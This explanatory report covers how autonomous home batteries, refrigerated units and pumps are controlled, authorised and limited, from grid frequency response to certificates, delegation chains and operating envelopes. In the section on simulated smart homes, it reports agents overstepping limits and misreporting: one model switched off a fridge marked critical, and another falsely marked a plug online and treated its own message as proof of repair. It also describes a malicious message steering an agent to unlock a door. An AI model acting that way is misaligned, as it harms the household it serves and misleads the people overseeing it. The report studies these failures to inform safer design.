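# Governing autonomous physical devices: who authorises them and whom they serve

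## Devices that act where they sense, and the parties around them

An autonomous physical device reads its own sensors, chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person or a distant computer. Examples include a home battery that discharges when the grid runs short of power, a refrigerated container that starts its compressor at sea, and a pump that stops when the well runs dry. The part of the device that chooses its actions is the controller. Engineers call the device's location the edge, to distinguish it from a remote data centre or control room. *The Internet of Collaborating Things* (Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of connected devices at more than 20 billion in 2025, although many of these only measure and report.

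Governing an autonomous physical device means deciding whose instructions it follows, whose interests it serves, who can stop it and who is responsible for the damage when it goes wrong. People faced these questions long before artificial intelligence, since even a thermostat acts without anyone approving each action. Most of the field evidence still comes from devices that follow fixed rules. Others learn their behaviour from data, and some newer ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

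### From measurement to physical effect

On a European or Australian grid the current alternates 50 times a second. When a large power station fails, demand exceeds supply, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls across the whole network. A battery in a garage can therefore detect a failure hundreds of kilometres away, without being sent a message, by measuring the frequency at its own connection point.

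The controller then applies a rule. AEMO's *Battery Energy Storage System guide to Contingency FCAS registration* (2023), which the Australian Energy Market Operator wrote for companies that sell emergency frequency support, describes two. A switching controller makes one step change in power when the frequency crosses a preset level. A variable controller does nothing inside a dead band around 50 Hz, and outside it changes its power in proportion to the deviation, a relation known as droop. In AEMO's worked example the dead band is 0.15 Hz and the battery reaches full power at a deviation of 1 Hz, which gives

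P = C × (d − 0.15) / 0.85

where C is the battery's capacity and d the deviation in hertz. If the frequency drops to 49.5 Hz, d is 0.5 and a 50 MW battery adds 20.6 MW. A 5 kW home battery on the same settings would add about 2 kW.

The slope is steeper in Britain. Under the Dynamic Containment service of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), a battery delivers 5 per cent of its contracted power at a frequency deviation of 0.2 Hz and all of it at 0.5 Hz. The dip that draws two-fifths of capacity from the battery in AEMO's example would therefore draw all the contracted power from a British battery, though the hardware could be identical. The device determines when it responds and how much power it delivers, but people chose the slope long before, in a contract and a registration test. Home batteries have provided this kind of response for years. According to Energy-Storage.news' *Australia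 prepares to open fast frequency response ancillary services market*, a group of them in South Australia, totalling 1 MW, responded to five frequency events during a storm one day in December 2019 and earned AU$132,047.

The controller in a refrigerated unit measures air temperature, starts the compressor when the reading rises above an upper limit, and stops it when the reading falls below a lower one. A carrier, a warehouse manager or a pharmacist usually chooses the temperature to hold, and may do so from another continent.

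*Toward a Modular Architecture for Embedded Agent Systems at the Edge* (Rüb and Gerhards, 2026) sketches a farm irrigation system in which cheap microcontrollers measure soil moisture and open valves by local rules. The microcontrollers occasionally fetch broader instructions from a remote server, such as to save water ahead of a drought. The local rules determine when water flows on a given day, but someone far from the field decides how much water it may have over a longer period.

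### Why the decision moves to the edge

The battery acts on its own frequency readings mainly for speed. NESO expects the full contracted response within one second of a 0.5 Hz deviation. In a worked scenario in EDF Energy's *How NESO Keeps Electricity Supply Stable Using Balancing Services, Part 2* (2025), a cable from Denmark carrying 1,400 MW trips at 14:05:37 on a January weekday. Batteries acting on their own frequency readings respond within the first second, and the frequency reaches its lowest point, 49.65 Hz, a moment later. The control room sends its instructions almost at once, but the first batteries to act on them deliver power only at 14:05:55, after the frequency has stopped falling. Slower reserves follow from 14:08 and 14:15, and the first gas-fired power station starts at 15:31.

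A full cold store, by contrast, warms slowly. Suppose a container holds 20 tonnes of frozen food and heat leaks in at 2 kilowatts. Warming one kilogram of frozen food by one degree takes roughly 2 kilojoules, so warming the whole load by one degree takes 40 megajoules. With the compressor off, the load's average temperature rises by one degree in about five and a half hours. The outer boxes warm sooner. A small vaccine refrigerator allows far less time because it holds few boxes and has a narrow permitted range. Pumps fall in between. A pump that runs dry can ruin its seals within minutes, but the tank it fills may last a day.

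The reason for a cold store to control itself is therefore unreliable connections, not speed. A container at sea or a pump in a remote valley may lose its link for hours, and the cargo or crops need attention before it returns. Even a good link adds delay. Rüb and Gerhards estimate that a simple decision takes under a millisecond on a microcontroller, while a query to a remote model takes 100 to 1,000 milliseconds and varies unpredictably. A delay that can jump tenfold is harder to design around than a constant one.

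Bandwidth and energy use also affect where data should be processed, and they do not always favour the device. A sensor that samples a motor's vibration thousands of times a second would need a great deal of bandwidth to send everything, so it makes sense to analyse the signal on the device and transmit only unusual readings. Radio transmission also drains small batteries. But running a language model locally takes watts, whereas an idle microcontroller takes milliwatts, and Rüb and Gerhards reckon that a device with one hard query an hour saves energy by sending it to a remote server.

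The last reason is privacy. A home battery's readings show when people wake, cook and go away. Local processing can keep that record in the house, whereas a remote provider sees patterns of use even when the data is encrypted in transit. But local control does not guarantee privacy, because a battery that makes every decision locally can still upload its whole log to the manufacturer each night.

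### What one can know in advance about a controller

With a fixed rule, an engineer can compute the action for every possible reading before the device leaves the factory. AEMO's registration procedure depends on this. A battery under 1 MW that joins a group does not need to be tested at its own address. The company runs one set of frequency tests for each type of device, which it can do off site, and then tests the group. This is sound only because two units with the same rule and settings respond alike. Faulty sensors and wrong settings can still cause unexpected behaviour, even though the rule itself is predictable.

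A learned controller is a function that a computer has fitted to data, such as a model that forecasts a household's evening demand and charges the battery to match. After training stops, the same input normally gives the same output, so an engineer can replay a past decision. But nobody can list the outputs for all inputs, and tests give error rates only for data like the test data. Conditions also move away from the training data, a problem called drift. *The uncomfortable question facing utility operators deploying AI at the edge* (Foster, 2026) describes how this happens in battery fleets when a new manufacturer's equipment arrives with a different data format, or when only some sites get a firmware update. Foster writes that drift can go unnoticed for months across hundreds of scattered sites. Foster's company sells software for managing such sites, so it has an interest in the warning,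 but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies wrote for operators of industrial equipment, lists the same risk.

Language-model agents are harder to predict. Engineers usually build randomness into a language model's output, as CISA notes, so identical inputs can lead to different actions. The range of actions is also much wider. A droop controller can only raise or lower power, while an agent can combine its software tools in ways that no designer specified.

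The best evidence for the three example devices comes from a simulated house. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave nine language models control of a home during a power cut, with four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. After the cut, devices came back in random states, some off and some with wrong settings, and the model had to restore them, starting with the critical ones. They did 810 runs, all on one hand-built test home. One of the best models, qwen3.8-27b, which fits on a home computer, repaired 94 per cent of the faults, while the weakest model repaired 20 per cent.

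The model gpt-oss-20b switched off a refrigerator even though its label marked it as critical because of the food inside. A fixed rule against cutting power to critical loads would have prevented this. When gpt-5-mini could not revive a television's plug, it published a message that marked the plug as online and later treated that message as proof of the repair.

The instructions mattered as much as the model. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez used an automatic method to improve the prompt, qwen3.8-27b, running the same house, kept the electric car's charge at 28 per cent on average instead of 20, but the share of critical demand it met during the outage fell from 84 to 62 per cent. An owner reading a test result for such an agent would need to know which prompt was used. None of the nine models was a leading laboratory's largest, and stronger ones may well make fewer mistakes, but they would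 still need to be tested together with their prompts and tools.

*LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) compares household appliance schedules made by five language models with those from a conventional optimisation program. On normal tariff days, the models' schedules cost close to the optimum. But when the researchers gave the models conflicting constraints, a low-cost schedule was not necessarily safe or even feasible. CISA says that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial settings, and that operators should limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

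### Small models near the machine, larger ones far away

One answer is to keep the language model out of the fast loop. In their June 2026 paper, Rüb and Gerhards divide the hardware into two tiers. A gateway is a small computer that costs about $50 to $200 and has enough memory to run a compact language model of a few billion parameters. It can reason locally and works fully offline. A microcontroller costs $2 to $10 and has less than a megabyte of working memory, far too little for such a model. It runs fixed rules and very small neural networks, and passes harder questions to a large model on a remote server.

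This design would handle a shaking pump motor as follows. The microcontroller samples the vibration continuously and stops the motor at once if it exceeds a hard limit. If the pattern is unusual but within the limit, the microcontroller sends a snapshot to an on-site gateway or the remote server, where a larger model diagnoses the fault and returns a command. Before the command reaches the motor, a hard-coded check with no AI in it blocks the command if it falls outside safe limits. If the link fails, the microcontroller falls back on its safety rules. A "governance layer" across both tiers logs every action and enforces the operator's policies over the whole fleet.

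*Agentic IoT*, a survey of the field by Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026), describes three similar tiers. Agents on devices act within milliseconds, agents on nearby servers within seconds, and agents in the cloud over minutes or hours, with each slow decision setting the goals for many fast ones. The survey places small language models on the devices, which is hard to reconcile with millisecond responses. Rüb and Gerhards put a local language model's response time at 200 milliseconds to several seconds, even on a gateway. Anything faster has to come from rules or tiny neural networks. For a battery that must deliver full power within a second, a language model could choose the week's settings but probably could not respond reliably to the dip.

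The two-tier design is only a proposal. Rüb and Gerhards report no measurements of their own and leave validation of the safety check to future work. Because the check is meant to enforce physical limits, it would stop a command to overheat a boiler but allow one to turn off a refrigerator, unless someone had written a rule to protect the food.

### What operators run in 2026

In *Load-Bearing*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on 3 December 2026, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to American infrastructure, including electricity and water, and that adoption is outpacing the means to protect against its risks. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer chances to intervene in real time or reverse course. As a precedent, they cite the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the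 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since.

Their argument covers AI of every kind, but much of what utilities have installed does not switch anything. Deloitte surveyed executives of 60 investor-owned US utilities in April 2026, according to the trade magazine T&D World. Full deployment exceeded pilot projects in 19 of 20 uses, with inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management furthest ahead. Inspection software flags a failing transformer, and a crew decides what to do. Foster reports that European battery fleets already run predictive models at individual sites, but that operators at EDF, ABB and Fluence say AI should advise and people should stay in the loop.

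The water industry's statements are less consistent. Xylem, a large equipment maker, says its principle is "AI recommends, humans decide, always". But David Torres, AI product manager for its software line, Xylem Vue, says that language-model agents can, "at times, trigger operational actions", according to Gulf Construction. In Informed Infrastructure's *Human-AI integration is redefining digital water management operations*, Torres cautions against delegating every decision. The article explains that agents can ask for human approval before certain predefined operations, which implies that other operations may go ahead without it. In October 2026, in Water Online's *Agentic AI Takes The Next Step In Addressing The Water Sector's Challenges*, the company described agents as only "beginning to deliver" value. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, so they are weak evidence of how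 many pumps an agent controls.

Conventional automation operates on a much larger scale. Vorrath (2026), in *Deniers and delayers*, reported in November that Australia's subsidy programme had passed 600,000 home batteries. Most of them serve their own household. Mehra (2026), in *Australia’s battery boom transforming the energy grid*, found that only about 24 per cent of battery owners had joined a virtual power plant, in which a company called an aggregator operates many customers' batteries together and sells their combined response. In early December one such scheme coordinated more than 7,000 home batteries, about one for every 85 in the subsidy programme, to help meet peak demand in a heatwave. Parkinson (2026), in *More than 7,000 home batteries orchestrated to help meet demand peak*, described this as the largest use of such a scheme in the country so far.

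Language-model control of household devices is somewhere between experiment and use. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) describes a research system, with released code, in which the model makes the scheduling decisions instead of passing them to a conventional optimiser. Home Assistant, the software in Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's test, runs in millions of homes, and a free add-on gives a language model more than 90 tools for operating it. An enthusiast can already connect a model to the refrigerator's plug. Hanafy and colleagues go much further, though only as a proposal, with devices that would find one another, check credentials and share sensors and motors with no person involved at the time.

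### The parties around the device

Even a simple device involves many parties. One party often holds several of the roles below, as when a farmer owns, runs and uses the same pump.

| Party | Home battery | Refrigerated unit | Water pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Household, landlord or leasing company | Container lessor, supermarket or clinic | Farmer, village or utility |
| User | People living in the house | Shipper with goods inside, clinic staff | Whoever draws the water |
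| Operator, who runs it day to day | Household or aggregator | Carrier or warehouse | Farm manager or utility control room |
| Maker | Battery manufacturer, which often also supplies software updates | Refrigeration company | Pump or controller company |
| Aggregator | Sells the combined response of many batteries | Pays cold stores to shift their electricity use | Pays for pumping at other hours |
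| Network operator, who runs the local wires | May limit power sent to the grid | May limit power drawn at busy times | May limit power drawn at busy times |
| Lender | Bank or solar finance company | Equipment financier | Company that sells pumps on instalments |
| Regulator | Energy and product-safety authorities | Food and medicines authorities | Water and environment authorities |
| People affected who have no say | Neighbours on the same wires | People who eat the food or receive the vaccine | Others who depend on the same groundwater |

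Any party on this list may also be a principal, whose instructions the device is designed to obey, or a beneficiary, whose interests it is designed to serve, or both. Owning the device does not by itself make a party either one. In a household that has joined a virtual power plant, the aggregator is a principal although it may not own any of the batteries, and the household may be owner, principal and beneficiary at once.

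The owner, principal and beneficiary can also be three different parties. For example, a leasing company might own a refrigerated container and rent it to a shipping line, which holds the password and sets the temperature to 5 °C. The cargo is vaccine that a health ministry has already bought, and the controller's job is to keep it usable until it arrives. The shipping line is the principal and the ministry is the beneficiary. The shipping line also pays for the electricity, so it saves a little with every degree it lets the container warm. The ministry cannot change the setting, but it bears the loss if the vaccine spoils.

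## How a device receives authority to act

The shipping line in the vaccine example can change the container's temperature because it has the password, but its right to do so comes from the lease. A former employee may still know the password, and a new lessee may have signed a lease but not yet received a password. Because the controller cannot read a lease, somebody has to express the right as a credential it can check, such as a password or a digital certificate, and that credential may leave out some of the lease's terms.

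### Four sources of authority

Authority over a device usually starts with ownership. The owner of a pump may run it, lend it or switch it off, within the law. A contract gives part of that authority to someone else, such as a tenant, a maintenance company or an aggregator. A network operator can instead gain authority through a grid-connection agreement, because it controls the connection the household needs. In return for connecting a battery, the operator may demand a limit on the power the battery exports. A statute can give someone authority over a device whether or not the owner agrees.

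The source of a device's authority matters most when someone wants to end that authority. A household can usually leave a virtual power plant by ending a contract, but it cannot cancel a legal duty, and it loses its grid connection if it rejects the connection terms.

In practice, the sources of a device's authority overlap. Since 28 September 2020, people who install solar panels in South Australia have had to appoint a "relevant agent", a company that can disconnect the system from the grid remotely. A home battery often shares the panels' inverter, the unit that converts their output to the grid's alternating current, so the same command may affect the battery too. According to SA Power Networks, the local network operator, the scheme exists to reduce the risk of major blackouts.

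The owner signs an authorisation for a company to act as the system's relevant agent, and the Department for Energy and Mining's *How do I register as a Relevant Agent?* offers standard wording. SA Power Networks may not connect a system that has no relevant agent, as the department's *Why is the Government of South Australia making these changes?* explains. The agent then acts on directions from the state government or another body with lawful authority. Its authority to switch the system therefore rests on the owner's signature, the connection rule and the statute. An owner who wants no agent can install a system that never exports power, which SA Power Networks' *FAQ's* describe as exempt.

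The energy retailer AGL argued during the consultation that SA Power Networks should disconnect systems itself, under its connection agreements, instead of relying on many agents who might each comply differently. That would probably be simpler in an emergency, but it would remove the owner's choice of agent. This choice is narrow, since every agent has to carry out the same directions. Agents differ mostly in their technology and their price, which the owner may have to pay for the life of the system.

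### From a signature to a command

Suppose a household in California adds its battery to a virtual power plant. The contract lets the aggregator that runs it discharge the battery on summer evenings, but never below 30 per cent charge. The aggregator must then enrol the battery with the local utility, which may also need to limit the battery's output.

Utilities in California enrol batteries using IEEE 2030.5, a standard for messages between electricity companies and their customers' equipment. The Common Smart Inverter Profile Working Group (2018) wrote a guide, known as CSIP, to using the standard with inverters. An aggregator starts the enrolment by sending the utility a list of the batteries it operates.

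The aggregator also needs a certificate, a file containing a public key and the signature of the organisation that issued it. The aggregator keeps the matching private key secret. Under CSIP, an aggregator or device receives its certificate only after conformance testing, which checks that it handles the protocol correctly.

The utility derives an identifier from the certificate. It runs the file through SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a 256-bit number, and keeps the first 20 bytes, or 160 bits. CSIP also has a short identifier of 36 bits, which fits into 12 decimal digits. With n devices and identifiers of b bits, the expected number of pairs that share an identifier by chance is about

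n² / 2^(b+1)

Among a million devices, about seven pairs would share the same short identifier, and practically none would share the same long one. The utility therefore uses the long identifier in its list of authorised devices.

When the aggregator's computer connects to the utility's server, the two sides perform mutual authentication. They exchange certificates, and each side checks that the other's certificate is intact, is in date and traces back to the correct issuer. Each side must also use its private key, so a thief who copies only the certificate cannot connect.

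The server next looks for the aggregator's identifier on its list of authorised devices. If the identifier is missing, the server returns an error. Otherwise, it applies access rights that determine what the aggregator may read, change or control. An aggregator sees only the batteries it manages.

The utility can now issue a command. Each scheduled command has a start time, a duration and a value. The example in the guide limits inverters to 95 per cent of their maximum output for one hour, starting about a day after the utility created the command. The server notifies the aggregator, which has 15 minutes to pass the command on to the batteries. The aggregator can then report that a battery has received, started or completed it. The next section explains which command prevails when two conflict.

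CSIP covers the link between the utility and the aggregator, but not the link between the aggregator and the battery. The battery may not even have a certificate, in which case the utility or the aggregator makes up an identifier for it. (A battery can also connect to the utility directly. It then has its own certificate and normally checks for new commands every ten minutes.)

The Department for Energy and Mining's *List of Relevant Agents* (2025) shows that the last link can take many forms in South Australia. One company controls the inverter through the manufacturer's cloud portal, another through a gateway box wired to it, and a third through an internet-connected relay. In the California example, the battery would accept the command because it came through the aggregator's account or gateway. The battery has no copy of the household's contract, so either the aggregator's software applies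 the 30 per cent floor or someone has to set it in the battery.

### What the steps prove

| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | An issuer has vouched for this aggregator or device | Who owns the battery today |
| Identifier | A record refers to this certificate and no other | Whether the owner knows about the record |
| Mutual authentication | Each side has the private key for a valid certificate | Whether the aggregator still has a contract with the household |
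| List of authorised devices | The utility has agreed to deal with this device | Who asked for the device to go on the list |
| Access rights | The utility permits these operations | Whether the household permitted them |
| Accepted command | The command came through a channel the battery accepts | Whether the household understood that this could happen |

None of this proves that the owner gave informed consent. That would require the owner to have understood what the aggregator could do with the battery and how much wear and loss of backup power would result, and to have been free to refuse.

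The CSIP guide leaves registration to each utility. An aggregator may telephone or email the utility to ask it to add a battery. The guide's sample record for an inverter contains two identifiers, a time, an "enabled" flag and links to other records, but no field for the owner or the contract. The guide also describes installers who keep a stock of authorised devices, which are on the utility's list before anyone has bought them, and register each device when they fit it.

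In South Australia, whoever completes the electronic compliance certificate selects the relevant agent on it. SA Power Networks addresses its instructions for this step to installers, so the entry records the installer's selection. The owner's written authorisation is better evidence of consent, but an owner who signs because the panels cannot otherwise be connected has agreed only in a limited sense.

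A utility could at least connect its technical record to the agreement by including a hash of the signed contract in a battery's registration. An auditor could then see which terms applied, though not whether the owner had understood them. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a similar remedy. It was published by the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that works on standards for digital identity. The system in the draft signed authorisations and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid authorisation. The remedy was a single signature that covered both.

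### What a grant should state

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes four terms. Authority is everything a party may do. A permission covers one operation, such as discharging a battery. A grant gives part of one party's authority to another under stated conditions. An approval is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive action, such as emptying the battery just before a storm.

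Zhou and Zhang point out that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. Permission to read a battery's charge level does not give an aggregator the right to sell the readings.

A sound grant names the grantor and the recipient, lists the permitted actions and conditions, and states when it expires and whether the recipient may pass it on. For the household in California it could look like this:

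| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Grantor | The account holder, as owner of the battery |
| Recipient | The aggregator, under its registered company name |
| Permitted actions | Read the charge level; discharge at up to 5 kW |
| Conditions | Between 4 pm and 9 pm, June to September; never below 30 per cent charge |
| Expiry | 30 September 2027, or the day the household moves out, if earlier |
| Passing on | To a named software contractor, for reading data only |

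The capacity in which the grantor signs, such as owner or tenant, is easy to overlook. A tenant may be able to agree to a tariff but not to extra wear on the landlord's battery.

Bucci and colleagues would also have the grant state its purpose. Current systems can record that a person consented but have no standard way to record why. Suppose the household agreed to the terms above to help prevent power cuts, and the aggregator uses them to profit from high prices on evenings when the grid has plenty of power. Every command stays within the listed limits, but a stated purpose would give the household grounds to object.

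The purpose of a permission is hard to enforce automatically. A fixed-rule controller can check the time against a 4 pm limit, but it cannot judge whether discharging the battery "helps prevent power cuts". A language-model agent can read the phrase but may interpret it too broadly. The purpose is probably most useful to the people who review the aggregator's conduct, while the controller enforces the numerical limits.

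### Passing authority on

A farmer might hire a contractor to run an irrigation pump. The contractor may start and stop the pump between 6 am and 6 pm and draw up to 200 cubic metres a day until the end of September. The contractor may not change the setting that stops the pump when the well runs dry.

The contractor then hires a monitoring company for the weekends. The contractor can let this company start and stop the pump on Saturdays and Sundays during the day. It cannot let the company run the pump at night or change the dry-well setting, because the contractor has no right to do either. If A₀ is the farmer's own authority, A₁ the contractor's and A₂ the monitoring company's authority under this grant, the rule is

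A₂ ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Each set of permitted actions must fall within the one before it. The farmer's own authority is limited too, so if the groundwater licence allows 150 cubic metres a day, the contractor cannot draw 200, even if the contract permits it.

The rule applies only to the authority a party passes on, so a recipient can do more if it has other grants. For example, the monitoring company might have a separate grant from the water authority to read the level of the aquifer, and it may use both grants in the same job.

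Daily totals need an additional check. Suppose a contractor with a limit of 200 cubic metres a day lets two companies draw 150 each. Both grants are within the contractor's limit, but together they allow 300. Comparing each grant with the one above it would not reveal the problem, so the pump, or a system that monitors it, has to keep a running total.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper about how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, suggest tokens that enforce the narrowing cryptographically. They would build on existing formats such as the macaroon, which works as follows. The farmer and the pump share a secret key k. The farmer's software writes the grant g and computes a signature

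s₀ = HMAC(k, g)

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute with the key but practically impossible to reverse. The contractor receives g and s₀. To add the restriction c, "weekends only", the contractor computes

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c)

and gives the monitoring company g, c and s₁, but not s₀. The company can add more restrictions in the same way. It cannot remove "weekends only", because it would need s₀ to produce a valid signature without it. The pump starts from k, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It can do this without an internet connection, although it cannot discover in this way that the farmer has since withdrawn the grant.

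The contractor could instead share the password with the monitoring company. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues), another early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this impersonation. It reserves "delegation" for grants that the grantor can revoke separately and whose use the grantor can trace. With a shared password, the farmer cannot shut out the monitoring company without also shutting out the contractor, and the log does not show which of them started the pump.

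Some writers oppose bans on delegation because a contractor who needs weekend cover and may not delegate will probably share the password, or relay the covering company's requests as its own. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper on permissions for AI agents, instead lets the grantor limit how many times a grant may change hands, and a limit of zero rules out any further delegation. Such a limit works only if the recipient cannot easily share the credential. It could make sense for a key inside a tamper-resistant chip, but not for a password written on a note.

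Another risk arises when a contractor works for several farms. Suppose the contractor's software has permission to operate pumps on farms A and B. Farmer A asks it to stop a pump but enters the number of one on farm B. The software stops the neighbour's pump because it has permission to operate it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem. The software should use only the permission farmer A gave it when handling farmer A's request, so that the command fails.

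In a long chain, the farmer cannot supervise everyone at the far end. Tomašev and colleagues propose that at certain points an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down the chain, or stop and ask the person at the start for fresh authority. Bucci and colleagues would instead trace responsibility one link at a time, so that the farmer holds the contractor responsible and the contractor holds the monitoring company responsible. The farmer then need not know the monitoring company, but this approach helps the farmer only if the contractor is still in business and able to pay.

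### Checking a grant when the device acts

A grant of authority that was valid when a farmer signed it may no longer be valid when the pump starts. Bucci and colleagues consider this gap the central weakness of delegated authority. They use the term "ghost execution" for cases where a credential still works after the job it was meant for has ended. For example, a contractor's login might still start a frost-protection pump in July, when the frost season is over.

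For critical infrastructure, Tomašev and colleagues recommend giving an agent permissions only when it needs them and only for the duration of the task, possibly with a person's approval. Routine tasks that are easy to reverse could have standing permissions. This division does not fit physical devices very well. A battery must respond to a drop in frequency too quickly to wait for permission, and a container at sea may be offline. Both need standing permissions for their main job, however critical it is. Permission at the time of use would suit rarer changes, such as a new droop setting or a higher temperature limit.

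Ibrahim and Li would check the entire chain of grants at every request. Their system stores people, agents, resources and grants as a network of links. It allows an agent to perform an action on a resource only if there is a person for whom all of the following hold:

- The person may perform that action on that resource.
- An unbroken chain of grants leads from the person to the agent, and the conditions on every grant currently hold.
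- The agent has an active session in an area that includes the resource.

The system provably never authorises an agent unless the agent meets all three conditions. A malicious message might lead a language-model agent to try to unlock the front door, but the system would block the command if nobody had given the agent access to the lock. This protection depends on every command passing through the system's check. If the agent can also control the lock through the manufacturer's app, it can bypass that check.

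The approach also allows a grant to carry conditions, such as approval by several parties. For the vaccine container, this condition could have barred the shipping line from raising the temperature without the health ministry's agreement.

Ibrahim and Li timed the system on synthetic versions of Google Drive and Slack with up to 786,000 links. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds, although the average check took up to 2.2 times as long as in the same system without agents. This is fast enough for most decisions about a battery or a pump. But the tests ran on a single computer, so the results exclude the time a request takes to reach a central server.

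A chain of grants can remain valid after the person who started it loses the ability to change or revoke it. Suppose the owner of a home battery is unconscious in hospital. The aggregator continues to sell her power under a valid contract, but she cannot ask it to keep the battery full before a storm. Bucci and colleagues want systems to take account of whether the person behind a grant can still authorise, redirect or revoke it. They call this "subject agency state" and distinguish five states: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. During a short absence, the device would continue under the person's earlier instructions. If the person seemed impaired, the system would not accept new instructions from them. If they stopped responding, authority would pass to someone they had chosen in advance.

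It is difficult to tell which state a person is in. Bucci and colleagues would infer it from signs such as presence, responsiveness and habits, which requires monitoring the owner. Even then, a healthy owner who ignores a battery because it works well may look much like an owner who cannot respond. Bucci and colleagues also leave open who should have the authority to decide. For a home battery, naming a second contact and asking the owner to confirm the grant once a year might be enough. A later section covers agency law, which determines whether a grant remains valid after its grantor becomes incapacitated.

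Another question is whether the owner may choose the agent. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) examines this for online accounts. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to have software do what the holder may already do by hand. The holder remains the account holder and can revoke the delegation. If the platform can veto such software, users and developers invest too little in it, because the platform can block it or demand a share of the gains once they have invested. If users have an unconditional right, some of the risks fall on the platform and on third parties. Zhang and Xu therefore favour requiring the platform to admit software that meets certified standards and letting it refuse the rest.

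The same conflict arises when the only way to control a battery is through its manufacturer's cloud account. South Australia's list of relevant agents partly resembles certification, since owners choose from companies that the government has assessed. But the list covers only remote disconnection, and it does not require a manufacturer to open its portal to the agent an owner chooses.

None of these proposals includes a test on a battery, a refrigeration unit or a pump. Tomašev and colleagues offer a conceptual design, and Zhang and Xu offer an economic model with illustrative simulations. Ibrahim and Li's benchmarks cover only office software. Bucci and colleagues refer to a demonstration at a workshop in April 2026, but report no trial on physical equipment. CSIP is much more mature, since California requires a certification programme for products that use it. There is good reason to think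 that a utility can identify an enrolled device, but much less evidence about how to manage grants of authority to AI agents that control one.

### Permissions that are too broad or last too long

The easiest way to connect an AI agent to a house is to give it the owner's login. The agent then inherits all of the owner's permissions. An agent installed to charge the battery cheaply may also be able to open the door and turn off the refrigerator.

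The risk from a login that grants more permissions than needed depends on the controller. A fixed rule or a learned model that only sets the battery's power cannot use the extra permissions, so the main danger is that someone steals the login. A language-model agent might use any tool the login gives it access to.

Users also tend to grant agents more permissions over time. Bucci and colleagues describe a user who at first gives an agent very few permissions and considers each new request carefully, then starts clicking "OK" without much thought, and eventually grants broad access to stop the interruptions. They recommend enforcing limits outside the agent instead of relying on instructions in its prompt. An agent that only needs to report a battery's charge should not have permission to discharge it.

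Bucci and colleagues warn that it is hard to know in advance which permissions a language-model agent will need. This should be easier for a single device than for office work. A pump has only a few operations, such as start, stop and change speed, and its owner can decide whether to permit each one. It is harder when one agent runs a whole house.

Outdated permissions are a separate problem, especially when goods or property change hands. *Use Cases for Authentication and Authorization in Constrained Environments* (Seitz, Gerdes and colleagues, 2016) describes a shipment of bananas from Costa Rica to Munich. The fruit vendor owns the sensors in the boxes, and their readings control the climate system in a container that belongs to someone else. Workers who move the boxes from ship to truck should see only the logistics data, and only while they are moving them. After the bananas ripen, the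 supermarket chain becomes the owner of the boxes. The owners may all be unavailable when someone needs access, and the sensors may be offline, so the devices must apply these rules by themselves.

Seitz and colleagues also describe a couple who sell a house full of connected devices. The buyers want to be sure that none of the permissions the sellers gave to friends, cleaners or repairers still work. The sellers want to erase private data from the logs, while the buyers would like to keep the heating records.

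CSIP takes a device's identifier from its certificate, so the identifier stays the same when the house is sold. Unless someone tells the utility or the aggregator about the sale, the battery stays on the list and keeps accepting commands under a contract the buyer never signed. The buyer also cannot delete every grant of authority. In South Australia, a solar system covered by the rules must remain open to remote disconnection whoever owns it.

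A change of tenant is easier to miss, because the owner stays the same. A tenant might enrol the landlord's battery in a virtual power plant, with the landlord's permission, and then move out. The aggregator may go on discharging the battery in the evenings and paying the former tenant, while the new tenant buys power from the grid to replace what the battery exported. An expiry date on the aggregator's authority would limit the damage, but a tenant can leave before that date. Tying the authority to the tenant's electricity account would be safer, because it would then end when the account closes, provided the retailer tells the aggregator.

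## Limits on the device and the ranking of instructions

A command given under a valid grant can still be unsafe for the device to carry out, or can conflict with another valid command. For example, an aggregator may ask a home battery to export 5 kW while the network operator allows 1.5 kW and the owner wants to keep some charge for a power cut. Designers therefore set limits that no command may cross and rank the commands that compete within them.

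### The operating envelope

The operating envelope is the set of actions a device may take at a given moment. An action belongs to it only if it is physically safe and the maker, the network operator and the owner all permit it. In symbols,

E(t) = S(t) ∩ M(t) ∩ N(t) ∩ O(t)

where S is the set of safe actions at time t, and M, N and O are the sets that the maker, the network operator and the owner allow.

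| Source of the limit | Home battery | Vaccine refrigerator | Irrigation pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | No charging when the cells are too cold | Air between 2 and 8 °C | No running dry |
| Maker | At most 5 kW in or out | A pause of some minutes between compressor starts | A maximum number of motor starts per hour |
| Network operator | At most 1.5 kW of export this hour | Less power at busy times | Less power at busy times |
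| Owner | Keep 2.7 kWh for power cuts | Sound an alarm and start cooling at 7 °C | Pump only at night |

Each party can narrow the envelope but cannot widen it beyond the limits set by the others. For example, an owner who gives up the whole reserve cannot export more this hour if the network operator's limit is already tighter. The formula leaves out the aggregator because it only chooses among the actions these limits allow.

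A power limit applies to a single moment, but a reserve depends on everything the battery has done since it last charged, so the controller has to look ahead. If the house draws on the battery all evening, the battery can obey every power limit from five o'clock onwards and still be down to its reserve by seven.

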